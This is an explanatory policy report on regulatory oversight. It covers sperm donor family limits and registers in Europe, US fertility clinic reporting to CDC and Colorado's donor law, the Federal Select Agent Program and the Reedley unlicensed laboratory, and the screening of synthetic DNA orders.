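The other 32 women would presumably have chosen different donors, some of whom would also have had hidden genetic faults. A family limit therefore does little to reduce the average risk to each child. The Belgian medicines agency puts the risk of a genetic defect from donated sperm at about the same as for natural conception. A limit does prevent one very bad fault from reaching hundreds of children, and it leaves fewer families to trace afterwards.

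A register could also have improved tracing. Doctors would have known how many children to look for, and an authority could have checked which clinics had contacted their patients. Tracing would still have required current addresses. Records have to last 30 years, and in that time clinics close, mothers move and the children grow up.

### The Dutch disclosure

In April 2025 the Dutch association of gynaecologists disclosed that at least 85 donors had 25 or more children each. The old Dutch limit was 25, so nearly all of them had probably exceeded it. The association could count them because a new central register had combined the clinics' records.

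Because the clinics kept separate records, donors had moved from one clinic to another undetected. An earlier IBTimes UK report described a man with 102 children through 11 clinics, or about nine per clinic. Clinics required donors to sign a promise not to donate elsewhere, but such a promise has little effect unless someone compares the clinics' donor lists.

Some breaches of donor limits could be found in a single clinic's records. Leiden's university hospital ran a sperm bank until 2004. NL Times' *Leiden hospital can't identify sperm donor for 80 children* reports that nine of the bank's donors had more than 400 children in total, including almost 90 by one man. The hospital could have noticed this from its own files if it had kept them properly, but it could not name the donor for 80 of the 1,141 children.

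It is unclear whether anyone has been penalised for the excess, but the inspectorate reportedly failed to enforce another rule, that Dutch donors may not be older than 45. *Inspectors fail to check the age of sperm donors* (Quell, 2026) summarises a television investigation, which reported that the inspectorate knew for at least six months that several private clinics were using older men's sperm and took no action.

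### Belgium and Denmark start to enforce their limits

Belgium's medicines agency had identified 121 breaches of the six-women rule by autumn 2026, 31 of them reported by clinics or inspectors that year. The agency attributes the rise in known breaches partly to more inspections, a new reporting application and more clinics coming forward, and warns that the total is still incomplete. The count is therefore better evidence of closer scrutiny than of worse conduct by clinics.

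The agency can issue a warning or require a clinic to correct its procedures. It has notified prosecutors when a clinic broke the limit with its own patients. Prosecutors may bring charges if the breach was deliberate or repeated, or if it endangered public health. A clinic that treated two women without knowing about 36 others treated elsewhere would be hard to prosecute, even though it contributed to the excess.

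Fertidata, Belgium's donor register, started in 2024 and lets clinics check a donor's remaining quota before using his sperm. At first it lacked older donations, so a donor who had reached his limit years before could look unused. Belgium plans to add data from 2007 onwards and to inspect every fertility centre by early 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *'Systemic failure': Belgium reforms sperm donation scheme after donor scandal* (2026).

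Another case soon showed how much old material there was to check. In July 2026 Cryos blocked a donor after two children turned out to have a variant in COL3A1, a gene that helps to strengthen blood vessels and organs. His sperm had gone to 24 countries, and 39 women in Belgium had used it to have 53 children. The Brussels Times' *Another 53 children in Belgium conceived with sperm from Danish donor* (2026) reports that two clinics had exceeded the limit. The women may have been treated before Fertidata existed, so this doesn't prove that it failed.

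Denmark's regulator had largely left the counting to the banks. One of its senior doctors told the broadcasters that compliance was "a trust-based system" and that the authority did not follow the numbers itself, but checked that banks had systems for keeping count and made spot checks. In September 2026 DR said the authority had reported European Sperm Bank to the police for allegedly selling sperm from 81 donors to too many Danish families. Hole (2026) wrote in *Flere sædbanker politianmeldt* that other banks had also been reported to the police.

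The authority's own review, published the same month, found that banks were keeping to the limit of 12, apart from past problems, particularly at one bank. It is hard to put much weight on this finding because the authority also explained that the law gave it no express power to supervise assisted reproduction, so it acted mainly when it had a suspicion. In October it admitted that it had also failed to make the on-site inspections that the rules require after a serious incident, such as the discovery of a genetic disease in a donor's child. B.T.'s *Styrelse erkender mangelfuld kontrol med sædbanker* (2026) gives the end of January 2027 as the deadline for an inquiry.

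In 2012 Denmark's board of health reported European Sperm Bank, then called Nordic Cryobank, to the police for acting too slowly over a different donor. Nine of his 43 children had inherited the genetic disease NF1 (The Copenhagen Post, *Sperm bank reported to police*, 2012). That scandal led to the limit of 12 families. The new rule was much stricter than the old recommendation, but the authority still relied on banks to count honestly and correctly.

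Other countries can do little to check a Danish bank's count. *Sædbank-skandalen* (Hole, 2026) reports that when news of the 81 donors broke, Norway's health directorate did not know whether Norwegian clinics had used any of them.

### Worldwide caps and a European register

European Sperm Bank has voluntarily limited each donor to 75 families worldwide since late 2022, and it offers some donors with a limit of 25. Cryos told reporters in June 2025 that it had no worldwide limit. A cap of 75 would have restricted the donor with the TP53 mutation, whose sperm more than 100 families used, but customers have to trust the bank's own count.

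Banks also earn more from a donor if they can sell his sperm widely. At European Sperm Bank, ten straws from a donor reserved for a single family start at €39,000, compared with just over €6,000 without a family limit. The difference roughly indicates how much income a bank expects to lose by reserving a donor, and suggests why it may be slow to stop selling a popular donor's sperm.

The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, a professional body, called in November 2025 for an immediate EU-wide limit of 50 families per donor. In August 2026 it recommended a common donor register and a common limit, according to B.T.'s *Europæisk organisation anbefaler fælles grænse for børn per donor* (2026). Belgium's medicines agency wants a European register, and four Nordic National Ethics Councils have recommended an international limit. European Sperm Bank supports both a register and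 a limit, but wants the limit set at 75. A German association of donor-conceived people wants a worldwide limit of six.

EU Regulation 2024/1938, on substances of human origin, is due to apply from August 2027. It will require sperm banks to keep donor registers so that authorities can monitor national limits, but it does not limit a donor's total number of children across Europe. If each bank or country keeps only its own list, a donor can stay within the limit on every list and still have far too many children in total.

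Austria shows how much the regulation leaves to each government. Its law allows three families per donor, but the politician Gudrun Kugler complains in a press release, ÖVP's *Kugler* (2026), that officials hardly check this because they lack the data. In November 2026 the health minister promised a central register for 2027. According to Österreichische IVF-Gesellschaft's *Spendenregister für mehr Kontrolle und Sicherheit* (2026), the draft law provides for registers in general terms but doesn't set out how a donor register would work. The society, which represents the fertility field, wants clinics to report every use of a donor and to check his total before treating another patient. It also wants the register to take account of use abroad.

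### Privacy and the supply of donors

European Sperm Bank refused to tell doctors how many children the donor had, arguing that the number is legally his personal data. Anyone who knows his donor number could also link the total to his health. Edwige Kasper, the biologist in Rouen who leads research on the case, replies that without the total she cannot reassure worried parents whose children have a different father.

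The privacy argument is much weaker against a confidential register than against publication. Before using a donor, a clinic needs to know only whether the family limit still allows it. An authority could answer yes or no without revealing his name, his health or the number of his children. But the authority would have to hold his real identity, because a man who sells sperm to two banks will have two donor numbers. Someone would also need permission to use the register to warn families after an alert.

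Supply is a more serious difficulty. Suppose 1,500 families need a donor. A limit of 75 families per donor would require at least 20 donors, a limit of 50 would require 30, and a limit of six would require 250. If a bank approves 5% of applicants, it must find 400, 600 or 5,000 men respectively. Stricter screening would add to the shortage. Allan Pacey, a fertility specialist in Manchester, says that banks already accept only 1% or 2% of applicants and would run out of donors if they tested for everything (Bibaleze.si, *Rakotvorna sperma*).

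Policy accounts for some of the shortage. Belgian clinics don't actively recruit donors, and donors there receive no pay, which a Ghent bioethicist says partly explains the reliance on Danish sperm. Belgium could change both, although payment raises ethical questions. If clinics cannot find enough donors, more women may turn to informal arrangements, which no register covers and where nobody has to screen the donor. A European limit of 50 families per donor would require far fewer donors than a limit of six, and it would still have stopped the donor with the TP53 mutation at less than half the number of families he reached.

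## Fertility clinics in the United States: compulsory reporting without a national licence

American clinics and sperm banks work in a single national market, so the federal government could apply one family limit or one clinic licence to all of them, but it has done neither. About 500 clinics offer IVF and similar treatments. The Congressional Research Service's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Regulation and Oversight* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes how different bodies oversee different parts of the clinics' work.

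| Part of the work | Who oversees it | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's results | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Compulsory yearly reports |
| Embryo laboratory | Two private organisations | Accreditation |
| Diagnostic laboratory, such as one that tests semen | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | Federal quality standards |
| Handling of sperm, eggs and embryos | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Registration, donor screening and inspection |
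| Doctor | State medical board | Personal licence |

A state can stop a doctor from practising, but the United States has no equivalent of the United Kingdom's HFEA, which licenses the clinic as a whole.

### What clinics report and how CDC checks it

The Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act of 1992 applies to clinics that handle human eggs or embryos, but not to practices that only perform insemination. Clinics must report every treatment cycle they start in a year, including those that fail, to CDC, the federal public health agency. For each cycle, they report the patient's medical history and diagnosis, details of the procedure, and any pregnancy or birth. CDC publishes each clinic's success rates so that patients can compare clinics.

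Publishing the results takes a long time because CDC has to wait for the births. A clinic must report a year's cycles by 15 December of the following year (CDC, 2024). According to CDC, the results normally come out at the end of the third year, so patients choose a clinic using figures that are about two years old.

Before publishing, CDC audits a sample of clinics. CDC's *Data Validation* describes the round of June and July 2023, when staff picked 35 of the 453 reporting clinics at random, with some adjustment for size and earlier audits. They compared each clinic's reports with its medical records for up to 40 cycles that led to a pregnancy and up to 20 that did not. At 35 a year, auditing every clinic would take about 13 years, slightly longer than at the HFEA's pace.

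The main sample contained at most 2,100 cycles, or about 0.5% of the national total. That is enough to estimate fairly well how common errors are nationally, but a clinic that exaggerates its results has a good chance of going undetected for years. Checks that start from reported cycles also can't, on their own, find cycles a clinic left out.

### Naming the clinics that stay away

For 2021, the latest year with both counts, 453 clinics reported and 48 (9.6% of the total) did not. CDC names the non-reporters in its annual report, along with any clinic that submits data but fails to verify them.

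Most of the clinics that did not report are small. CDC's *Commonly Asked Questions* estimates that the system still covered about 98% of cycles. The 453 reporting clinics performed roughly 414,000 cycles, so the other 48 would have performed about 8,400, or about 175 each, compared with more than 900 at an average reporting clinic.

Both percentages depend on CDC knowing which clinics exist. CDC keeps a list with the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), a professional body, and tracks closures and mergers. A clinic unknown to both CDC and SART would appear in neither count, so coverage of 90% of clinics is probably a maximum. In its report for 2009, CDC asked readers to write in if they knew of a clinic missing from both of its lists (CDC's *Appendix C*).

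Bad publicity is the main penalty for not reporting. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains in *ART Reporting Requirements*, a model bill for states, that the Act "lacks a strong enforcement mechanism". Even so, nine in ten clinics report. Most of them probably benefit from reporting, because patients look for published success rates and may distrust a clinic that has none.

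A clinic with poor results has the opposite incentive, because it may lose fewer patients by appearing on a list of non-reporters, which few people read, than by publishing a low success rate. The clinics that patients most need to know about could therefore be the most likely not to report. There is no evidence that this explains why the 48 clinics did not report, and a small clinic may lack the staff to do the paperwork.

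### Embryo laboratories and donor testing

The Act also required the government to draw up a model programme for certifying embryo laboratories. CDC did not release it until July 1999, and explained in *HHS Releases Quality Standards for State Certification of Laboratories* (1999) that each state could choose whether to use it. No state appears to run such a programme today. CDC says that two private bodies, the College of American Pathologists and the Joint Commission, certify laboratories, and the Act allows approved accreditors to do this in states without their own programme. A state may have tried the model and dropped it, but there is no sign that any did.

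CDC publishes whether each clinic's laboratory is accredited, but it does not endorse either accreditor. The federal standards for diagnostic laboratories cover sperm counts but not fertilising an egg or freezing an embryo, because those procedures are not diagnostic tests.

FDA rules cover a different danger, the spread of infectious disease. Laboratories, sperm banks and others that handle sperm, eggs or embryos must register with FDA, screen donors and label what they store. FDA inspectors can visit without notice. CDC could also check the FDA register for clinics missing from its own list.

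An exception covers embryos that a couple made for themselves and later decide to donate. In 2016 the FDA clarified that the couple may donate them even if the egg or sperm provider never met the donor rules. The agency recommends testing in these cases but does not require it.

The rules aim to prevent infection, so they leave out most genetic conditions and do not limit how many families can use one donor. They would not have excluded the Danish donor with the TP53 mutation. Each American sperm bank decides whether to do more genetic testing or set its own family limits, and how strict to be.

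### CDC's register after the staff cuts

On 1 April 2025 the health department laid off the six people at CDC who ran the clinic data system, as part of a much larger round of cuts. Axios' *As Trump administration champions IVF, it cuts key CDC staff* (2025) noted that Congress had mandated the team's work. In The Hill's *HHS layoffs undercut Trump’s pledge to be ‘fertilization president’*, former employees said they had thought the layoffs were a mistake and expected the team to return.

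Clinics were still legally required to report, but the people who analysed and published the reports had gone. CDC had also announced new data fields and checks, due to start with treatments in 2025 (CDC, 2024). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main professional body, says in *The U.S. Federal Government and Reproductive Health* that the cuts "effectively halted" the system. ASRM has an interest in the matter, but the Congressional Research Service also says that the work paused.

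In reports accompanying the 2026 budget, Congress has since told CDC to restore the programme and rebuild its expert staff. It also asked CDC to start publishing data on health complications and on what happens to each embryo. CDC had not begun publishing these data by November 2026, and it is unclear whether the agency has rehired anyone.

Some data collection seems set to continue. In April 2026 CDC gave the contractor Westat an order worth up to $2.4 million for work that could run until October 2030, according to the contract tracker HigherGov (2026). That is about $540,000 a year, or little more than a dollar per cycle. But a contractor that gathers data doesn't replace officials who decide what to ask, investigate odd results and publish the answers.

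Publication is well behind schedule. The most recent year in CDC's *ART Success Rates* is still 2022, although the results for 2023 should have appeared at the end of 2025. By November 2026, CDC had not published even the 2022 annual report, in which it names the clinics that failed to report. The delay also weakens enforcement, because a clinic that stopped reporting after 2021 has not yet faced the Act's main penalty of being named.

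SART has partly filled the gap. In April 2025 it published its members' results for 2023, with 371 clinics reporting, or about three-quarters of those in the country (SART, 2025). Its members performed 389,993 cycles in 2022, about 90% of the national total of 435,426. That total is from CDC's *Assisted Reproductive Technology National Summary Report 2022* (2024), as cited in a summary by RRM Academy, a site that favours other fertility treatments. This coverage is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but SART cannot compel the other clinics to take part, and a federal register matters most for those clinics.

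Clinic fees cover most of the HFEA's costs in Britain, whereas the CDC team depended on the federal budget and on each administration's willingness to employ it. A fee on clinics might have made the team harder to cut, though a government can also close a self-funded office. The Data Rescue Project archived a copy of the CDC's files in August 2026, which preserves only the data already collected.

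The FDA lost about a fifth of its staff in the same period. ASRM warns that inspections of reproductive laboratories and tissue banks could slow. The concern is reasonable, but ASRM gives no figures showing that inspections have fallen.

### Colorado's donor law

Colorado is the main exception to the national pattern. In 2022 its legislature passed a law on sperm and egg donation that went far beyond anything in other states, according to Above the Law's *Colorado Is Poised To Pass A Groundbreaking Donor-Conceived Person Protection Act* (2022). Senator Stephen Fenberg introduced the bill on 22 April, less than three weeks before the session ended.

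Colorado's law requires gamete banks, which store and supply sperm or eggs, to have a state licence and keep records. Originally, donors had to agree in advance that any resulting child could learn the donor's identity and medical history at 18. An early version limited each donor to ten families in or outside Colorado, and the legislature later raised the limit to 25.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 22-224* (2022) also covers gamete banks in other states if they supply people in Colorado. The state can't easily inspect a bank in California, but it can shut the bank out of the Colorado market by refusing it a licence.

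The family limit has a weakness also seen in the Netherlands. Fenberg (2022), in *Senate Floor Amendment*, described it as a limit per donor for each agency, bank or clinic. On that reading, a man who sells sperm to two banks could supply 50 families without either bank breaking the rule. Fenberg's stated purpose was to make it easier for donor-conceived people to contact their donor and half-siblings. That purpose would be partly defeated if the donor's children formed two groups of 25 or more half-siblings, each unaware of the other.

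Legislators changed the law twice before it had much chance to work. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-223* (2024) gave officials six more months, until January 2025, to write the detailed rules. The law took effect that month, and organisations had until July to obtain a licence. A draft of the second act, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB25-1259* (2025), claimed that "invasive reporting requirements" were putting donors off, but the legislature dropped this claim from the final statement of purpose.

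Colorado Politics' *Governor signs bill adding protections for IVF* (2025) describes the act as a rollback of disclosure requirements for donors, although the act includes a promise to preserve "important transparency and reporting requirements". The psychologist Julie Bindeman, who chairs ASRM's group of mental health professionals, told legislators in *Testimony in Opposition to HB25-1259* (2025) that the bill undermined the rights of donor-conceived people. Members of the profession therefore disagree more than its support for light regulation might suggest.

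No fine, licence refusal or licence withdrawal under the law seems to have become public so far. This is weak evidence of whether the law is enforced, because the licensing deadline was only in July 2025.

### Would a licence be better?

The obvious argument against national licensing is that it would raise the price of IVF, and any increase will exclude some patients. One cycle can already cost more than $25,000, and only 16 states require insurers to cover the treatment, according to SAN's *As Americans have fewer babies than ever, more come via IVF*. The HFEA's fee of £115 for an IVF treatment is less than 1% of $25,000, but staff time, delays in opening clinics and a smaller supply of donors would probably cost more than the fee and are harder to estimate.

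Professional self-regulation has also had some success. SART published its first report on clinics' results in 1988, four years before Congress made reporting compulsory. ASRM and SART issue guidelines, and in 2022 doctors placed a single embryo in 86% of transfers. This makes twins less likely, which matters because 63% of IVF twins were born prematurely, compared with 12.5% of single babies. Almost 97% of births at SART clinics in 2023 were of single babies, although no national licence required single-embryo transfers. Better laboratory methods may have helped as much as the guidelines did.

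Guidelines leave each clinic to make many of its own rules. Ducharme (2026), in *Many IVF Clinics Set Age Limits. Doctors and Policymakers Are Pushing Back*, reports that clinics may turn away patients in their fifties, and younger ones if doctors doubt that treatment will work or fear complications. Much of this may be good medicine, but a clinic that competes on its published success rate also has a reason to avoid patients whose treatment is less likely to work. The CDC reduces this incentive by publishing separate rates for each age group, but patients of the same age can still have very different chances of success.

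Some of the loudest critics of the present system also have moral objections to parts of the industry. In a comment to CDC, the Ethics and Public Policy Center worries about the "commodification of women and children" and calls the field the "Wild West" of medicine (EPPC, 2024). Clinics may suspect that such critics want licensing as a way to restrict IVF. "Wild West" is an exaggeration, because federal and state rules already apply.

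A better argument for licensing is that nobody knows how safe the embryo laboratories are. The data CDC lists do not include laboratory accidents, such as a freezer failure that destroys embryos. The United States has no equivalent of the HFEA's yearly count of incidents, so neither side can show whether licensing would prevent many accidents.

Comparing success rates in the two countries wouldn't settle the question, because the patients differ. In 2022, excluding cycles done only to store eggs or embryos, 42.8% of American cycles for women under 35 led to a live birth, compared with 27.7% for women over 40. If clinics in two countries both achieved these rates, but 70% of patients were under 35 in one country and 30% in the other, with the rest over 40, the overall rates would be 38% and 32%. That six-point gap would come entirely from age. Differences in funding, the use of donor eggs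 and how each country counts a cycle could create further gaps.

The case for a licence seems strongest for embryo laboratories, where mistakes can be irreversible and federal standards are limited. Private accreditors already have standards and inspectors, so Congress could make accreditation a condition of operating without creating an American equivalent of the HFEA. A modest fine would be enough to deal with missing reports, provided that CDC has the staff to identify clinics that haven't reported.

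## Dangerous pathogens: registering laboratories and screening buyers of synthetic DNA

Congress created a national licence for laboratories that hold anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus, which it has never done for fertility clinics. CDC and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly manage the Federal Select Agent Program, which has run since 2003. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin needs the programme's approval first. The government has also begun to control purchases of synthetic DNA, because companies make it to order and a buyer with enough skill might use it to build a listed virus outside a registered laboratory.

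### From the list to the certificate

The list names more than 60 agents that could seriously harm people, livestock or crops, such as smallpox virus, ricin and the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease. A laboratory that holds any of them has to register. This rule is easier to apply than a threshold based on size, because a laboratory director can check the laboratory's stocks against the list. But a laboratory doesn't have to register if the only dangerous microbes it holds aren't on the list.

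Officials review the list every two years. APHIS (2024) removed five agents, effective January 2025, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect both livestock and people. Those three had been the agents most often registered with CDC. A laboratory that held nothing else on the list can now leave the register without changing its work. A fall in registrations after 2024 would therefore be poor evidence that fewer laboratories handle dangerous bacteria.

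To apply, an organisation describes its building, the agents it wants, the work it plans and the people who will have access. It also names a responsible official, a role similar to that of the "person responsible" at a British fertility clinic. Officials read the application, inspect the site and, if both meet the requirements, issue a certificate that normally lasts three years. The programme's term for this is registration, but in practice it is a licence, because officials can refuse, suspend or revoke it.

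At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held certificates, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for that year, which was still the newest on CDC's reports page in July 2026. Universities and colleges made up 36% of them, state and local governments 29% and companies 17%. Just over half had registered for at least one "Tier 1" agent, the group that officials consider most open to deliberate misuse.

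New applicants can wait a long time. Officials reviewed 15 applications during 2024, only three of which had arrived that year. They approved seven, including one submitted in 2019, and six were still pending in December. Registered laboratories also need approval for many changes, such as adding a room or starting a new line of work. Officials approved 960 such changes in 2024.

### Checking everyone with access

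The programme licenses the organisation and screens each person who will handle the agents. A unit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) searches electronic records for facts that legally bar someone from access. Approval lasts three years, after which the FBI checks again.

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During the year, officials granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals and refused 18 people, or about one in 235 decisions. Seven of the 18 were in the United States unlawfully, six had a serious criminal conviction, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one was legally barred for a reason relating to mental illness. Four appealed and lost.

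The refusal rate is so low partly because universities and companies are unlikely to put forward someone they expect to fail. The check may therefore deter more people than it catches, though the figures can't show how many. Its main weakness is that it searches for past events, so a scientist with a clean record and bad intentions would pass.

### Inspections and transfers

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some of them unannounced. That is almost one for each registered organisation, although some were inspected more than once. CDC audits a much smaller share of fertility clinics. In 2025 the programme issued 164 final inspection reports, after an average of 19 working days, and 88% met its 30-day target.

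Nobody may send a listed agent to another laboratory without prior approval, and the recipient must be registered. Officials can check the sender's inventory against the recipient's, because both should change by the same amount. Officials approved 231 transfers in 2024. The sender was unregistered in 75 of them, either because the material came from abroad or because a hospital or similar laboratory had found it in a sample.

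Such finds are common. A hospital testing a feverish patient may discover that its technicians have been growing a listed agent, the bacterium that causes tularaemia. It must then notify the programme and either register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. The programme received 1,484 of these notifications in 2024, roughly 360 of them from unregistered laboratories. The notifications serve the same purpose as the second list described earlier, but they miss laboratories that are deliberately hiding.

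### Losses, releases and sanctions

Laboratories must also report immediately if a listed agent is stolen, lost or released. In 2024 they reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts. Releases include small accidents such as a needle-stick or a spill outside a safety cabinet. Nobody fell ill as a result. The programme referred all nine losses to the FBI. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight cases resulted from poor record-keeping, such as failing to update the inventory after using up a vial.

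Of the 273 releases, 83 happened at registered organisations and 190 elsewhere, where staff are usually in more danger because they may not know what they are handling. Unregistered laboratories offered medical checks or treatment to 876 people after releases, compared with 69 at registered ones. The programme says that no laboratory worker has died from working with these agents at a regulated laboratory since 2003, and that it knows of no illness among the public. These are good results, but the claim about workers covers only deaths and excludes unregistered laboratories, where most releases now occur.

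When inspectors find a serious problem, they can let the organisation follow a voluntary correction plan under close monitoring. An organisation that declines has 30 days to fix the problem before it risks losing its registration. Officials can suspend all or part of a registration, revoke it, or refer the case to investigators who can seek fines. They report possible crimes to the FBI. Knowingly holding a listed agent without registering is also a federal crime.

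The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. One organisation began a correction plan, and officials referred another for possible fines over its inventory records. Because inspections are frequent, good compliance is a more believable reason for so few penalties here than it is for Australia's "benign big gun" regulators, but outsiders have little other evidence. The confidential hotlines for reporting concerns received one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015.

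### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a California town of about 25,000, noticed a bad smell and a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Code officers normally deal with problems such as unsafe buildings, but this one had found an unlicensed laboratory with vials labeled with the names of dangerous diseases. The discovery became national news in 2023.

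The business had already attracted attention in nearby Fresno. The Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted in scheme to sell millions of faulty COVID* (2026) reports that the business's owner, Jia Bei Zhu, sold COVID-19 tests imported from China as American-made. A dissatisfied customer sued in 2022, and a court ordered an inspection of the Fresno site. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* reports that inspectors found pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers in fridges. If this was at the Fresno site, outsiders saw the material before the code officer did. But the inspection was about test kits, and prosecutors say Zhu moved the business to Reedley under another company name.

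The FDA then opened an investigation. Investigators from the FDA and CDC met Zhu in May 2023, when he gave a false name, and the authorities arrested him that October. The FBI later said that the pathogens could no longer be identified and posed no threat to the community, according to *非製造生化武器* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

The same article lists labels for Ebola, HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and COVID-19. Only Ebola virus is on the select agent list, so a private laboratory could keep samples of the other four without telling the programme. No one could confirm the Ebola label. Congress investigated the case, which drew attention to how few laws cover small independent laboratories.

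*Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken 2024), a guide for members of Congress, describes the programme alongside a national biosafety manual and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA. The manual is advisory, and the guidelines mainly bind institutions that receive NIH funding. A privately funded laboratory with unlisted pathogens can therefore operate without being bound by any of the three.

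Prosecutors charged Zhu under laws unrelated to holding pathogens. In May 2026 a jury in Fresno convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud, distributing substandard medical devices and lying to the FDA. He faces up to 31 years in prison. The judge was due to sentence him in August, but ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reported that sentencing was postponed so the defence could ask for a new trial. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported a further delay on 27 October.

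In January 2026 police in Las Vegas found what looked like another laboratory in the garage of a short-term rental house. A company registered under one of Zhu's aliases owned the house, and police said the items resembled those from Reedley. Someone who had worked there tipped off investigators more than two years after Zhu's arrest. An unhappy customer, a garden hose and this tip led to the discovery of the three sites, and the federal register played no part. Similar laboratories could go undetected without such chance clues.

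### How a DNA company screens an order

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). This was a problem for any rule that relied on controlling samples, because a person could now obtain a virus without one. A few years later, companies began developing software to check orders for synthetic DNA.

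A customer normally sends the company a file containing the desired DNA sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks, or nucleotides. Screening software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, looking for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code associated with harm.

Screening software has to examine parts of an order as well as the whole, or a buyer could hide a dangerous sequence inside a harmless one. Under the 2024 federal framework, sellers checked every overlapping stretch of 200 nucleotides (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Checking shorter stretches makes dangerous sequences harder to hide but produces more false alarms, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives.

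If the software finds a match, an employee checks the customer. Drawing on experience at a company that sells synthetic DNA, Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the seller looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the order. A vaccine researcher at a known university, for example, may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus. This is a know-your-customer check, which governments have also considered requiring of cloud companies that rent out computing power.

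The seller can ask for more evidence, refuse the order or report it, but should keep a record in any case because investigators may need to trace the purchase years later. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), advises customers to keep records too if they pass a sequence of concern to someone else.

Independent tests have found that some sellers filled orders that proper screening should have stopped.

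### From an honour system to a funding condition

Most American screening has been voluntary. Many large sellers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol. Gammack calls it useful but "largely an honor system". Guidance from the federal health department (HHS, 2023) also only recommends standards.

The first rule tied to federal funding came on 29 April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes how researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from sellers that followed the framework. Sellers attested to their own compliance and chose their own screening software. Buyers could look them up in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. An authority that relies on these attestations knows which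 sellers claim to screen, but not whether they do.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime sellers had little idea what the government would require, and pressure for a law grew. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA companies, signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

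The White House finally issued its replacement on 5 November 2026. It will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main changes:

- Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
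- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and send test orders to suppliers, so a company's own word will no longer be enough.
- Screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening service has not authorised.

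The penalties are much heavier than before. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution. In the inequality from the first section, F could be hundreds of millions of dollars for a large research university. That may be too much, because officials might do nothing rather than cut off a whole university over one careless purchase. It is too early to know how they will use this power.

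The policy applies only to laboratories that take federal money, so it leaves out privately funded researchers, companies and individuals. A business like Zhu's could have ignored it. A later president could also change it without asking Congress.

### Bills in Congress and the European proposal

A binding law would close the funding gap. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Democrat Amy Klobuchar supports. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) says the bill would direct the commerce department to make sellers screen orders and customers. The bill would cover every company that sells to American customers and use audits and test orders to check compliance, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

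The House of Representatives has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the next Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. NTI wants the sponsors of the two bills to agree on a single text and get it passed early in that Congress. California legislators have proposed a similar state law, but Gammack warns that buyers could easily get round a patchwork of state rules.

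| Rule | Whom it binds | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium's protocol | Member companies, by agreement | No legal penalty |
| Health department guidance, 2023 | Nobody | None |
| Federal framework, 2024 | Researchers with federal life sciences funding | Grant conditions; sellers vouched for themselves |
| White House policy, 2026 | The same researchers | NIST tests; loss of funding for up to five years |
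| S. 3741, if Congress passes it | All sellers to American customers | Audits and test orders |

Other governments are working on similar rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American policy with initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would create binding duties for sellers across its member states if the European Parliament and national governments adopt it.

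### Why one careless seller matters

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies are in China, though their share of sales may differ a good deal. An American rule cannot force a Chinese company to screen a customer in a third country. Hopkins argues that the size of the American market could help, because foreign companies may adopt American standards to sell there. Sellers with no American customers could still ignore those standards.

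High coverage is less reassuring for synthetic DNA than for fertility clinics, because a malicious buyer can look for a seller that doesn't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests.

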